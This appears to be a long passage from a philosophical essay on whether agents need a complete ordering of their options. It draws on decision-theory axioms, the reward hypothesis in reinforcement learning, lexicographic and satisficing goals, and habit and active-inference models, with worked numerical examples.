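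The traveller from the earlier example shows how these axioms lead to averaging. She is indifferent between Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. Continuity guarantees that some such chance exists. She must choose between two lotteries, one with a 60 per cent chance of Bangkok and the other with a 40 per cent chance of Cardiff, each giving Amsterdam otherwise. By independence, she can replace Bangkok in the first lottery with the mixture she considers equally good. The first lottery then gives a 0.6 × 3/4 = 0.45 chance of Cardiff, which is better than the second lottery's 0.40. This 0.45 is also the first lottery's expected benefit when Cardiff is worth 1 and Amsterdam 0.

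An agent may satisfy some of the axioms and not others. Levi's Mr Unsurething, for example, violates independence. His two choices, between P and Q and between R and S, differ only in the payoff for drawing one of the 89 white balls, and within each choice that payoff is the same on both gambles. Independence therefore requires him to prefer R to S if he prefers P to Q.

Independence also rules out preferring a coin toss between two options to having either one for certain. But some reinforcement learning systems receive a bonus for acting unpredictably. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) reconciles this bonus with the axioms by applying independence to chance in the environment but not to the agent's own randomising.

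### The reward hypothesis

In reinforcement learning, an agent receives a number, called a reward, at each step. In 2004 Richard Sutton, one of the founders of the field, proposed the reward hypothesis, which holds that all goals and purposes amount to "maximization of the expected value of the cumulative sum of a received scalar signal". Michael Littman taught it in a 2017 lecture, and Sutton's textbook with Andrew Barto includes it. Bowling and colleagues point out that if the hypothesis is true, and if we accept John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals, then solving reinforcement learning would be enough to build artificial intelligence. The hypothesis matters for agency because, if it is true, everything with a goal has a complete ordering of alternatives, with meaningful differences in value between them.

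Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) test the hypothesis mathematically in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*. They imagine a designer who has a task in mind for a learner and can convey it only through rewards. The rewards are "Markov", meaning they depend only on the current step. A task might be a set of acceptable policies, a partial ordering of policies, or a partial ordering of possible courses of events. Abel and colleagues prove that each kind includes tasks that no Markov reward can express.

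Their main example has two states and two actions, and is easier to follow with light switches. A robot alternates between two rooms, and its policy says whether to leave the light on or off in each. Alice wants exactly one light on and doesn't mind which. Let the rewards be *a* for on and *b* for off in the left room, and *c* for on and *d* for off in the right room.

| Policy | Acceptable? | Reward per round |
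|---|---|---|
| Left on, right off | Yes | *a* + *d* |
| Left off, right on | Yes | *b* + *c* |
| Both on | No | *a* + *c* |
| Both off | No | *b* + *d* |

The two acceptable policies together earn *a* + *b* + *c* + *d*, and so do the two unacceptable ones. If each acceptable policy earns 10, at least one unacceptable policy earns 10 or more. Alice therefore can't pick rewards that make both acceptable policies better than both unacceptable ones. Giving later rewards less weight doesn't help, since it changes how much each room counts but leaves the two totals equal.

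Such tasks don't seem to be rare. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, Markov rewards could express only some of the tasks, and the expressible share fell as the acceptable policies became less alike.

However, the light-switch task is a problem for rewards without memory, not for scalar value. If Alice can make the reward in the right room depend on what the robot did in the left one, she can give a reward of 10 whenever exactly one light is on. Assigning each whole policy a single number, 1 if it is acceptable and 0 if not, also represents the task.

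### The fifth axiom

Bowling and colleagues set out to find exactly which goals the hypothesis covers. They begin by fixing what its words mean:

- A goal is a preference relation between lotteries over histories, which are finite sequences of observations and actions.
- An agent prefers one policy to another if, from some point in time onwards, it always prefers the histories that the first policy produces.
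- Rewards accumulate with a discount, which may differ from step to step.
- Reward captures a goal if it orders policies in the same way as the goal does.

On this reading, they prove that a Markov reward captures a goal if and only if the goal satisfies the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and a fifth, which they call temporal γ-indifference. The fifth axiom is about what an extra step at the beginning does to the comparison between two histories. Let *t* be the step, A and B the histories that might follow it, and *u* the utility of a history. In numbers, the axiom requires

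*u*(*t* then A) − *u*(*t* then B) = γ(*t*) × [*u*(A) − *u*(B)],

where γ(*t*) lies between 0 and 1. The extra step may shrink the difference between the two histories, but it can't reverse it. Suppose a good lunch is worth 10, a poor one 4, and an hour's wait has γ = 0.5. After the wait, the good lunch is better by 3 instead of 6.

Bowling and colleagues state the axiom without numbers, as an indifference between two lotteries. When γ is 1, the agent faces an even chance of A or B and doesn't care which of the two the extra step delays. If all five axioms hold, the utility of a history builds up one step at a time:

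*u*(*t* then A) = *r*(*t*) + γ(*t*) × *u*(A),

where *r*(*t*) is the reward for the step. If the hour's wait has a reward of −1, waiting for the good lunch is worth −1 + 0.5 × 10 = 4.

The light-switch task violates the fifth axiom. Alice's robot should prefer to leave the right light off after leaving the left one on, and to leave it on after leaving the left one off. The earlier step reverses a preference about the later one, which no value of γ allows.

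The first four axioms already make value scalar, because they give every history a utility. The reward for a step can then be the change in utility it causes. These rewards add up to the total change in utility, but computing each one may require the entire history so far. The fifth axiom adds only that the reward can be computed from the latest step alone.

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh assume a weaker condition on time, memorylessness, which means that what has already happened doesn't affect how the agent ranks possible futures. Each step then has two numbers, a reward and a positive multiplier on the value of everything that follows. For example, a step with reward 2 and multiplier 3, followed by a future worth 5, gives 2 + 3 × 5 = 17. The multiplier can be greater than 1, so a step can increase the weight of what follows as well as reduce it. To get a plain sum of rewards, they need a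 stronger axiom that sets every multiplier to 1. In both cases, the value of a whole history is a single number.

### Goals that break the axioms

Bowling and colleagues show that goals with a constraint on an average can violate the first four axioms. An ordinary example is delivering as many parcels as possible while keeping a van's average fuel use within budget.

| Plan | Parcels | Fuel left over |
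|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0 |
| B | 10 | −2 |
| C | 0 | 2 |

The van should prefer A to B, because B exceeds the fuel budget. But an even chance of A or C averages 2 parcels with 1 unit of fuel to spare, while an even chance of B or C averages 5 parcels and exactly meets the budget. The van should therefore prefer the second gamble to the first, and this reversal violates independence.

An aversion to variance can also violate independence. Suppose an agent scores a gamble by its average payoff minus three times its variance. It prefers a certain 3 to a certain 1. An even chance of 3 or 1 has an average of 2 and a variance of 1, so it scores −1, and the agent would rather have the certain 1, although the gamble can't pay less. Someone who values the second million less than the first is also averse to risk, but she satisfies all four axioms. Bowling and colleagues discuss an agent that dislikes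 variance and has to remember what it has already won. A richer description of its situation solves that problem, but adding memory can't make the scoring rule here satisfy independence.

In *The Reward Hypothesis is False*, Skalse and Abate prove that no scalar Markov reward can express certain tasks with several objectives, certain risk-averse tasks, or certain "modal" tasks, which concern what the agent could do as well as what it does. Bowling and colleagues would probably reply that the hypothesis holds for all goals that meet the conditions of rationality. This reply may work for a theory of rational goals, but it is weaker for a theory of agency, because a van that keeps to its fuel budget is still an agent even though its goal violates independence, one of those conditions.

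### Safety first, output second

Each of these goals violates independence. An agent can also satisfy independence, have a complete and transitive ordering, and still have no scalar value. Imagine a factory controller that prefers the option with the lower probability of an accident, and considers output only when these probabilities are equal. This is a lexicographic ordering, like that of a dictionary, which uses the second letters of two words only if the first letters match.

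The controller can choose a safe option with an output of 0, or a risky option with an output of 100 and an accident probability of *p*. Suppose an engineer tries to reproduce its choices with a scalar score that subtracts a penalty *L* from the output if there is an accident. The safe option scores 0 and the risky one scores 100 − *pL*, so the risky option scores higher whenever *pL* is below 100.

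| Penalty *L* | The score favours the risky option when *p* is below |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 1 million | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 billion | 1 in 10 million |

The controller refuses the risky option whenever *p* is above zero, so no finite penalty reproduces its choices. An infinite penalty also fails, because it makes every risky option equally bad, whereas the controller prefers a 1 per cent risk to a 2 per cent risk. The controller violates the continuity axiom. It prefers an output of 100 to an output of 0, and an output of 0 to an accident, but no gamble between an output of 100 and an accident is exactly as good as an output of 0.

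A score can still make the same choices as the controller when the set of options is limited. If outputs never differ by more than 100, and unequal accident probabilities always differ by at least 1 in 1,000, any accident penalty above 100,000 puts safety first. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) uses a similar method to train search agents, which look up information to answer questions. An answer scores between 0 and 1 for accuracy, and progress in finding the right material adds at most 0.25, so a fully right answer always outranks a fully wrong one. But accuracy doesn't have strict priority, because an answer that scores 0.6 for accuracy and earns the whole bonus gets 0.85, which beats an answer that scores 0.8 and earns no bonus.

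The controller's ordering is complete and transitive, but if risk and output can each take any value in a range, no assignment of single numbers can represent it, even one that carries only rank. Each level of risk would need its own interval on the number line, running from the number for the lowest output to the number for the highest, and no two intervals could overlap. Every interval contains at least one fraction, so each level of risk would have a different fraction. That is impossible, because the fractions can be listed one after another and the levels of risk can't.

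### Axioms for priorities

In 1954 Melvin Hausner showed that preferences that satisfy the other three axioms of expected utility, but not continuity, can still be represented numerically if each outcome gets a list of numbers instead of one. The agent averages each entry separately and compares the lists entry by entry, starting with the most important.

*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) extends Hausner's theorem to decisions over time. If preferences are also memoryless, each step has a list of rewards and a table of multipliers for future values. More important values can affect less important ones through the table, but not the reverse.

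Hausner's theorem doesn't specify how long the lists are. Shakerinava and colleagues therefore add an axiom, Safety First, under which any chance of an unsafe outcome makes a lottery worse than every safe one. They also assume that continuity holds among the safe lotteries. Two numbers are then enough. A safe outcome with utility *u* gets (0, *u*), and an unsafe one gets (−1, 0). A lottery with a 10 per cent chance of an unsafe outcome and a 90 per cent chance of a safe outcome with utility 50 averages (−0.1, 45). It ranks below a safe outcome at (0, 1) because −0.1 is less than 0.

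Suppose a step with a reward of 10 comes before that lottery, with no discount. The pair becomes

(−0.1, 0.9 × 10 + 45) = (−0.1, 54).

The reward for the step counts only in proportion to the chance that no accident follows.

An agent with such priorities can plan in much the same way as one that maximises a single number. Shakerinava and colleagues prove that, in a finite environment with discounting, some fixed, deterministic policy is best from every starting point. The agent can follow it by choosing the action with the best list in each situation. With constrained goals like the van's, the best policy may have to randomise and may depend on where the agent starts. Shakerinava and colleagues trace the difference to independence, which lexicographic goals satisfy and constrained goals violate.

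They concede that objectives that allow no trade-off may be uncommon in practice. In a real factory, two options would hardly ever have exactly the same accident probability, so the controller would almost never consider output, and would stop production even to reduce the risk by one in a trillion. A more sensible controller might ignore small differences in safety. For example, it could keep every option whose accident probability is within one percentage point of the safest option's, and then choose the one with the most output.

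| Option | Accident probability | Output |
|---|---|---|
| X | 0% | 0 |
| Y | 0.8% | 50 |
| Z | 1.6% | 100 |

This controller chooses Z when offered Y and Z, but chooses Y when offered all three, because adding X lowers the cut-off to 1 per cent and rules out Z. That violates alpha, so no ordering of the three options fits its choices. But it is hard to see why the more sensible controller should have a weaker claim to be an agent than the stricter one.

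### Is reward enough?

In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) go further than the reward hypothesis, suggesting that intelligence, including perception, language and social intelligence, "can be understood as subserving the maximisation of reward". One of their examples is a kitchen robot whose only reward is for cleanliness. To earn it, the robot would have to tell clean utensils from dirty ones, remember where they are, and persuade young children to make less mess.

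Silver and colleagues define reward as a scalar. They hold that it can represent weighted combinations of objectives and different attitudes to risk, and they regard methods with several objectives as solutions to special cases. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) dispute this in *Scalar reward is not enough*, and argue that scalar rewards can encourage unsafe behaviour where safety is critical. The factory controller example partly supports them, because a weighted combination can represent any fixed rate of exchange between safety and output, but a strict priority has no such rate.

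In *Reward is not enough*, Glukhov (2022) objects that the kitchen robot could also maximise cleanliness by getting rid of the utensils, the pets and the family. This is a good objection to rewarding cleanliness alone, but not to scalar reward, because a single score that also gave enough weight to the family's survival would rule out that plan. Glukhov grants that designers could build constraints into the reward, but replies that a person would have to supply them and revise them whenever the household gained a pet or a child.

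He also doubts that one reward function could capture why people start businesses, since some want money while others want to belong or to accept themselves. He argues that if we enlarge the reward to include everything about an entrepreneur's circumstances, we can no longer tell what she is maximising. This is his best argument, because such a reward, like the policy-matching reward, would fit whatever she did and so could not explain why she did it.

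In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) list the reward hypothesis as the third of three assumptions that have shaped the field. They recommend dropping the first two, which are a focus on environments at the expense of agents and the idea that learning ends when a system has found a solution. They ask only for more care with the third. A designer who writes down a Markov reward assumes that the goal satisfies all five axioms, often without noticing. This excludes some attitudes to risk, because of independence, and goals whose values can't be compared, as some philosophers believe of happiness and justice, because of completeness.

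The objection from completeness is the most fundamental, because numbers can't represent incomparability. If the lawyer's and the clarinettist's careers really are incomparable, no scalar represents their values correctly, with or without memory. Even critics who think of goals differently tend to accept the theorem. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025), for instance, uses the five axioms to explain how the goals of evolved organisms differ from the kind the hypothesis was meant to cover.

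*The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) compares rewards to words. A reward of 7 means nothing by itself, and two sets of rewards mean the same thing if they represent the same preferences. The paper lists about a dozen "languages" for goals and classes several, including lexicographic, constrained and satisficing goals, as more expressive than Markov reward. On this view, preferences come first and a scalar is one way to represent some of them. That seems right, and it suggests that the necessity claim should be about orderings rather than numbers.

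### Does the last step need a number?

A defender of scalar value might reply that an agent with several values can still take only one action, so it must eventually convert those values to a common scale to determine which option is best.

*General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a training method that scores a system's responses on several dimensions separately, then adds the scores using weights that depend on the context. A response that exploits a flaw in one score can still lose if it does badly enough on the others.

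Even then, an option's value may change from one choice to the next. Suppose the forager gives food a weight of 0.8 when it is hungry and 0.2 when it is not, with the rest of the weight on safety. Patch A, which scores 10 for food and 0 for safety, is worth 8 to the forager when it is hungry and 2 when it is not. The forager uses a single number each time it chooses, but that number depends on both the patch and the forager's hunger.

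The factory controller doesn't need a scalar even for a single choice. It rejects every option riskier than the safest, then picks the remaining option with the most output, without ever adding safety and output together. It can't be using a hidden scalar that ranks every possible option either, because no such scalar exists when risk and output vary continuously.

An agent with gaps in its ordering can also select an option without a common currency. As we saw with Sen's rule, it can reach a maximal option by moving only to options it prefers. Suppose the forager considers its patches in the order D, A, B, C. It doesn't prefer A or B to D, so it keeps D until it reaches C, which it does prefer. If it starts with A, it keeps A to the end. One pass through the menu is enough because if the forager preferred an option it had passed over to the final one, then by transitivity it would also have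 preferred that option to the one it was holding at the time, and would have swapped. Four patches take three comparisons, and where several patches are maximal, the order in which the forager considers them determines which one it takes.

We could write the result of each comparison as 1 or 0, but this number would only show whether the forager prefers one patch to another, not the value of either. Some animals' brains may put very different goods on a common scale when choosing, but that wouldn't mean that everything that chooses must do so.

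## Can something act without comparing options?

An agent that considers its options in pairs still compares them, but some systems don't seem to compare options at all. A knee jerks when a doctor taps it, a commuter takes her usual route without thinking, and a trained network turns a camera image into a steering angle. If something can be an agent while acting only in these ways and having no ordering of alternatives, then agency doesn't require one.

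One way to check whether a system orders its options is to remove the one it normally takes. If a forager stores a score for each patch and its usual patch floods, it goes to the one with the next-highest score. A system that can't switch to another option probably had no ordering of the alternatives.

### Reflexes

Imagine a cleaning robot with two rules. It turns left when its bumper touches something, and otherwise it drives forward. It could turn right in the loose sense that a different internal state would make it do so, but nothing in the robot represents turning right as an alternative. If a fault stops it from turning left, it keeps sending the same command until its battery runs out.

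*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (Kagan, Earp and colleagues, 2025) puts simple reflexes and on/off thermostats in a class of systems that map inputs directly to outputs and have no memory. It argues that an agent must at least be able to change how it responds as a result of its own past activity. If that is right, the robot isn't an agent and so isn't a counterexample. But the condition doesn't mention ranking, so a system might meet it just by acquiring new reflexes. Forming a habit may be an example.

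### Habits

On the traditional view, a stimulus triggers a habit directly, and the animal doesn't need to evaluate the expected outcome. Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig (2019), in *Habits without Values*, built a computational model of this view, in which taking an action directly strengthens the tendency to take it again. *A Sequential Sampling Approach to the Integration of Habits and Goals* uses the same learning rule:

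new strength = old strength + α × (target − old strength).

In a simple version, the target is 1 for the action the animal just took and 0 for every other action, and α sets the speed of learning. The formula has no term for whether the action was rewarded.

The editorial *On the Nature and Scope of Habits and Model-Free Control* describes a rival account, in which animals use rewards and punishments to estimate the long-run value of each action in each situation. They then act on these stored values, even if their needs have since changed.

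The two accounts can be hard to tell apart. Suppose a rat has turned left in a maze ten times and found food worth 1 each time. If α is 0.2 and everything starts at 0, the habit strength of turning left is 0.89. If the rat instead updates a stored value at the same speed, using the reward as the target, that value is also 0.89. If the experimenter then removes the food and the rat turns left again, the stored value falls to 0.71, but the habit strength rises to 0.91.

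Some recent evidence favours repetition as the source of habits. *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure* used computational modelling and found that people learned habitual sequences of actions through repetition only. *Cognitive computational model reveals repetition bias in a sequential decision-making task* also reports that people have a bias towards repeating actions, and that this bias doesn't directly depend on past rewards. But value may still have some influence. Eder and Dignath (2019), in *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action*, reviewed experiments in which a cue prompts an action that once earned a particular reward. Making the reward slightly less attractive, for example by letting the participant eat plenty of it, didn't weaken the tendency to act, but making it thoroughly unattractive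 substantially disrupted that tendency.

Even a habit that depends only on repetition involves a kind of ordering. If we block the left arm of the maze, the rat may fall back on its next-strongest habit. The strengths of its habits rank all its actions, and in the model they help to select what it does. But they rank actions by how often and how recently the rat has taken them, not by how good they are. Similarly, nail-biting may be someone's strongest habit when she is nervous, without her thinking it is the best thing to do.

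A defender of the necessity claim could reply that a habit gets its ordering from earlier choices. Repetition can't explain the rat's first left turn, and perhaps the rat turned left because it preferred the smell of food to no smell. Many habits may start this way, but the formula would strengthen a random first turn in the same way.

### Policies that store no values

Some reinforcement learning systems estimate how much reward each action will bring. Policy-gradient methods instead adjust the policy directly, so that actions followed by high reward become more likely.

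Suppose a learner can go left or right and has a score for each action, both starting at 0. A formula called softmax converts scores into probabilities by raising the number *e* to each score and dividing by the total. Both actions therefore start with a probability of 0.5. The learner goes right and receives a reward of 2. With a learning rate of 0.5, the simplest policy-gradient update gives

right: 0 + 0.5 × 2 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.5  
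left: 0 − 0.5 × 2 × 0.5 = −0.5.

The probability of going right is now about 0.73.

If going left would have earned 3, the learner now favours the worse action, just because it happened to try that one. But if it had gone left, each score would have moved by 0.75 in the opposite direction, so the updates favour left on average. With small enough steps, the learner will probably end up going left almost every time. It will have done so without ever storing an estimate of what either action is worth. (Many practical versions do learn such estimates during training, but the finished policy can act without them.)

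We can list the learner's actions from most to least probable, and this list is always complete and transitive. Whether it ranks the actions by how good they are is another matter. Suppose a forager can go to a patch with 3 units of food or a patch with 1, and a predator is waiting at one of them. The forager gets nothing if it meets the predator. If it goes to the rich patch a quarter of the time, it averages 0.75 units wherever the predator waits:

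predator at the rich patch: 3/4 × 1 = 0.75  
predator at the poor patch: 1/4 × 3 = 0.75.

No other policy guarantees the forager 0.75. If the predator waits at the rich patch three-quarters of the time, each patch is worth 0.75 to the forager. The patches are then equally good, but a forager following this policy is three times as likely to choose the poor one.

Some policies don't even produce a list of options. A network that steers a car may output a single angle, say 12 degrees, without scoring 11 or 13 degrees. The reward used to train the network ranked results, but the network itself need not contain an ordering. When it steers, it maps a situation to an action, as the cleaning robot does, though it responds to far more situations.

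### Taking the first thing that is good enough

*Rationality within Reason* (Schmidtz 1992) describes satisficing as a rule for when to stop searching. A diner who satisfices walks along a cafeteria counter and takes the first meal that is tasty and nutritious enough. A diner who optimises keeps looking until he reaches the end or runs out of time, then takes the best meal he has found.

Suppose the diner would give the soup a score of 6, the curry 9, the pie 7 and the salad 3, and any dish that scores at least 5 is good enough.

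| Order along the counter | The satisficer takes | The optimiser takes |
|---|---|---|
| Soup, curry, pie, salad | Soup | Curry |
| Salad, pie, soup, curry | Pie | Curry |
| Curry, salad, soup, pie | Curry | Curry |

The satisficer's tastes are the same in all three rows, so only the order of the dishes explains why he takes different ones.

Many economists would say that a satisficer is really optimising, once we count the time and effort of searching. Schmidtz disagrees, because satisficers and optimisers stop for different reasons and need different information. Suppose a diner has found the soup. He thinks that searching further would take time and effort worth 1, with an even chance of finding something worth 3 more than the soup. The expected gain is 0.5 × 3 − 1 = 0.5, so an optimiser keeps looking. A satisficer stops because the soup is good enough, and he doesn't need to know the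 probability or how much time and effort the search would take.

The satisficer never compares two dishes, but his standard still orders them. Soup, curry and pie pass, so they tie at the upper level, while salad fails and is alone at the lower one. This ordering is complete and transitive. The earlier split between kept and rejected patches did not fix an ordering, because a patch could be kept on one menu and rejected on another. Here each dish passes or fails regardless of what else is on the counter. The satisficer therefore supports the weak necessity claim, though he shows that an agent can have an ordering without comparing its options.

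An observer could easily mistake this ordering for a finer one. If the dishes always stand in the order soup, curry, pie and salad, the diner takes soup whenever there is any, curry when the soup has run out, and pie when only pie and salad are left. His choices fit a strict ranking that puts soup above curry. But he would have scored curry higher than soup if he had walked past the soup to consider it.

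The standard can also change. Schmidtz imagines a house-hunter who expects a long search but finds a satisfactory house within five minutes. She may buy it, or she may decide her standard was too low and raise it. A house-hunter who has seen only disappointing houses for two weeks may lower hers.

Tyson works out how someone chooses if her standard depends on the menu. In his example, she faces four options worth 0, 1, 2 and 3, and accepts everything worth at least 1. If the option worth 0 is removed, she accepts only the option worth 3. This violates alpha, because the option worth 1 is acceptable on the larger menu but not on the smaller one. No ordering therefore fits her choices in the ordinary way.

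Tyson's explanation is that a larger menu is more complicated, so the chooser notices fewer of her own preferences. He assumes that any preference she notices on a large menu is one she would also notice on a smaller menu with the same two options. He also considers a restriction on how the standard may move: when options disappear, it may rise, but it falls only if nothing left would have met it. He proves that choices from finite menus fit a rule of this kind exactly when two conditions hold:

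- If the chooser keeps anything from a large menu that was also on a smaller one, she keeps everything she kept from the smaller one.
- Her choices from pairs never form a cycle.

So a satisficer with a movable standard can still have a complete ranking of her options. But Tyson also shows that we can't tell from her choices whether she does. If we assume that her preferences contain no cycles, the same choices fit both a complete ranking and one with gaps. Tyson's paper opens by quoting Kenneth Arrow, who wrote in 1951 that many writers thought economics needed an ordering of all alternatives, but that he saw "no logical necessity for this viewpoint".

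Satisficing may also be common because it is simple. An optimiser who sees options one at a time has to remember the best one so far, whereas someone with a fixed standard only has to recognise an acceptable option. Salant models choosers as automata and measures the complexity of a rule by how many internal states it needs. He proves that any rule simpler than utility maximisation is subject to framing effects, where the way the options are presented can affect the choice, as in the cafeteria example.

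### Agents without reward

Some researchers have designed agents that don't maximise reward. Thomas Ringstrom's Self-Preserving Agent works out which states each of its policies would lead to, and when it would reach them. It treats things like money and energy as further states to reach. For example, in a video game that lets a player carry at most 999 coins, it would represent the number of coins and its limit directly instead of adding up a reward for each coin.

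The agent has no reward, but it still ranks its plans by a number. It selects its goals by looking for the greatest gain in "empowerment", a measure of how much control it has over its future states. In fully predictable surroundings, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different states the agent could bring about within a given number of steps. A place from which it can reach eight states scores 3 bits, and a place from which it can reach two scores 1 bit.

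In *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2024) propose that agents try to keep their future behaviour as varied as possible. They call this the maximum occupancy principle and measure variety by entropy, which is higher when an agent spreads its probability over more possible paths.

For example, an agent might face three doors. One leads to a room with four available actions, one to a room with two, and one to a dead end where the agent can only stay put. If we look one step ahead and ignore discounting, the value of each room is the natural logarithm of the number of actions there, or 1.39, 0.69 and 0. The agent applies softmax to these values and chooses the doors with probabilities of 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. Each of the seven possible paths is equally likely.

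This explains why such an agent tries to stay alive although nobody rewards it for doing so. Death is a state with only one thing to do forever, so its value is 0. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues compared simulated agents of this kind with agents that maximise reward:

- In a building with four rooms and a food source in each, the occupancy agent visited all the rooms and headed straight for food when its energy ran low. An agent rewarded for food spent most of its time near one source, and one that moved at random soon starved.
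- A simulated mouse lured a cat around an obstacle to get at the food behind it. The occupancy mouse went clockwise and anticlockwise about equally often, while a mouse rewarded for staying alive went clockwise about 90 per cent of the time.
- A cart with a pole hinged to it kept swinging the pole from side to side, as if it were dancing. A cart rewarded for not letting the pole fall held it almost upright.
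- A four-legged robot learned to walk, jump and spin, though its only instructions were which states would end the simulation.

These agents behave very differently from reward maximisers, but they still rely on valuation. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues call occupancy an intrinsic reward and give every state a value. Alex Kiefer's *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (2025) also describes the agents as selecting policies that maximise the expected value of states. The agent at the three doors ranks the doors by how varied a future each offers, and it stores and uses that ranking.

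Under this valuation, an action earns more when the agent was less likely to take it: 0.69 if its probability was 1/2, and 2.08 if it was 1/8. A fixed reward for each action in each situation can't have this effect, because some policy without randomness would then always be among the best, so the case also bears on the reward hypothesis. The agent sometimes takes the door it ranks lowest, by design, because the policy it ranks highest is a random mixture that includes that door. "Take the best" therefore describes only how it selects a policy.

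### Active inference

In active inference, a theory that began in neuroscience, an agent has one model of what it expects to happen and another of what it prefers. *Active Inference as a Model of Agency* (Da Costa, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes how the agent scores each possible sequence of actions by its "expected free energy". One part of the score, risk, measures how far the predicted states differ from the preferred ones. The other part, ambiguity, measures how uncertain the agent's observations would be even if it knew the true state. The agent is more likely to follow sequences with lower scores.

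Suppose a forager's preference model gives a probability of 0.9 to being at a patch with food and 0.1 to being at one without.

| Patch | Predicted chance of food | Risk | Ambiguity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark | 1 | 0.11 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| Sunlit | 0.5 | 0.51 | 0 | 0.51 |

The dark patch certainly has food, but the forager's senses are no better than chance at detecting it there. In the sunlit patch, it can see whether there is any. It therefore favours the sunlit patch, although it expects less food there. The forager is still ordering the patches, but by a less familiar quantity than expected food.

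Mylonas and Moreno-Bote (2026), in *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, tested several of these theories in the same environment, a grid of 25 squares with food sources in opposite corners. An agent could tell whether a source had food only by standing on it. The occupancy agent kept travelling between the two corners, while the active inference agent and an agent that maximised empowerment each usually settled near one of them. An active inference agent can be set to follow its scores more or less strictly. At one setting, its lifespan and the randomness of its actions were similar to the occupancy agent's, but it still switched corners only 3.8 times per thousand steps, compared with 13.3 for the occupancy agent. All three agents rank their options, though the criterion they use clearly affects how they behave.

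Da Costa and colleagues also use active inference to describe living things. They interpret the probability of what will happen, given the agent's past, as its preferences. On this interpretation, an organism prefers whatever it is likely to bring about. A simulated agent that calculates a score for each sequence represents an ordering, but an organism that merely fits the description may only behave as if it had one. If so, the worry that any behaviour fits some ordering returns.

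### Choosing without deciding

In *Decision Taking versus Action Determination* (2012), the computer scientist Jan Bergstra separates choosing from deciding. He uses "action determination" for selecting the next action from a menu, as a driver does when a traffic light turns red. A decision requires someone in a particular role who has explicit intentions, expects the decision to serve those intentions, and produces a piece of information that leads others to act. Signing a contract for a second-hand car is a decision in this sense.

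Bergstra concludes that software agents constantly choose but rarely decide. He thinks that animals never decide and that people don't decide when they act in real time. He admits that this depends on a "sufficiently exotic" definition of a decision.

Neither of Bergstra's definitions mentions an ordering, so his distinction does not by itself support a defender of the necessity claim who says that only deciding requires one. A driver can determine her action by following a rule of conduct such as "stop at red", and a buyer can decide to sign the contract for the only car she has looked at, as long as she expects it to serve her purposes. Bergstra says that real-time choice can be rational if it rests on a theory of what to optimise, which allows for choices made without such a theory.

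### Denying choice or stretching "ordering"

The steering network is a harder case for the necessity claim than the satisficer or the reward-free agents, because it has no scores or standard to rank its options by. A defender could deny that the network chooses anything. This is easy to accept of a jerking knee, and fairly easy to accept of a driver who brakes out of habit, because she ranks plenty of other things and can override the habit if an ambulance is behind her. But the network has no other way of acting. If it drove through a city as well as she does, slowing down for children and finding a way round roadworks, the defender would have to say that it never chose to turn. That would leave open whether the network was an agent, and the defender can't assume it wasn't, because that is what the necessity claim is supposed to show.

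One could instead let "ordering" cover dispositions that nothing in the system represents. If an obstacle rules out 12 degrees, the network may steer at 8 degrees, and if another rules out 8, it may steer at 15. An observer could use such cases to build a ranking of angles, which might even predict how the network steers on other roads. But the ranking wouldn't explain why the network steers at 12 degrees, because the network doesn't use it to calculate the angle. The original argument was that something in the agent must favour the option it takes, so the agent must have a ranking. In the network, a chain of calculations leading from the image to 12 degrees favours that angle, and those calculations don't have to involve any other angle.

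## Do brains and organisms rank their options?

A steering network can turn an image into an angle without ranking anything, and an animal might turn sights and smells into movements in the same way. To find out whether animals rank their options, some researchers record brain activity and look for signals that encode how good each option is. Others observe what animals choose from different sets of options and check whether any ordering fits those choices.

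### Why an ordering might evolve

The philosopher David Spurrett argues in *The Descent of Preferences* (2018) that natural selection will sometimes favour animals that represent how good their options are. He defines a preference as a state inside the animal that represents the expected value of an action or situation. An animal with a system of such states represents an ordering of its options, though it needn't be conscious of the ordering or represent any goal.

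His argument starts from the fact that an animal has one body and many uses for it. Any action uses energy, water and time, exposes the animal to predators, and rules out other things it could have done. The benefits are just as varied, and both benefits and drawbacks depend on the animal's surroundings and condition.

Suppose an antelope sees a waterhole with a leopard nearby. The risk has a value of −8, and drinking has a value of 2 if the antelope drank an hour ago and 20 if it is badly dehydrated. Going to the water is then worth −6 in the first case and 12 in the second. An antelope that always avoids leopards may die of thirst, and one that always drinks when it sees water will take pointless risks. An antelope can do better than both if it attaches values to its actions and adjusts them as its needs change.

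These values can't be in a concrete unit such as calories, because an animal may most need food at one moment and water or time at another. Spurrett concludes that the unit must be more abstract, and he calls it utility.

He doesn't claim that this is the only way animals could choose well. The psychologists Shizgal and Conover did claim this, after studying rats that traded sugar solution against electrical stimulation of the brain. They wrote that orderly choice is possible only if the animal represents all its options on a single dimension. But some behaviour clearly works without such a dimension. Sea slugs will eat almost anything, including eggs, but while they are laying their own eggs they release a hormone that stops them eating. Because laying switches off eating, the slug doesn't have to represent its eggs as bad food.

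Spurrett thinks an animal run entirely by such switches would lose out. If safety always overrides food, the animal gives up any amount of food for a tiny gain in safety, much as the factory controller gives up output. An animal that switches between modes such as foraging and fleeing still needs values. Herring gulls in brooding mode still favour some eggs over others, depending on size, shape and colour. When an animal should change modes also depends on what it stands to gain and lose, and very hungry animals often tolerate risks that well-fed ones avoid.

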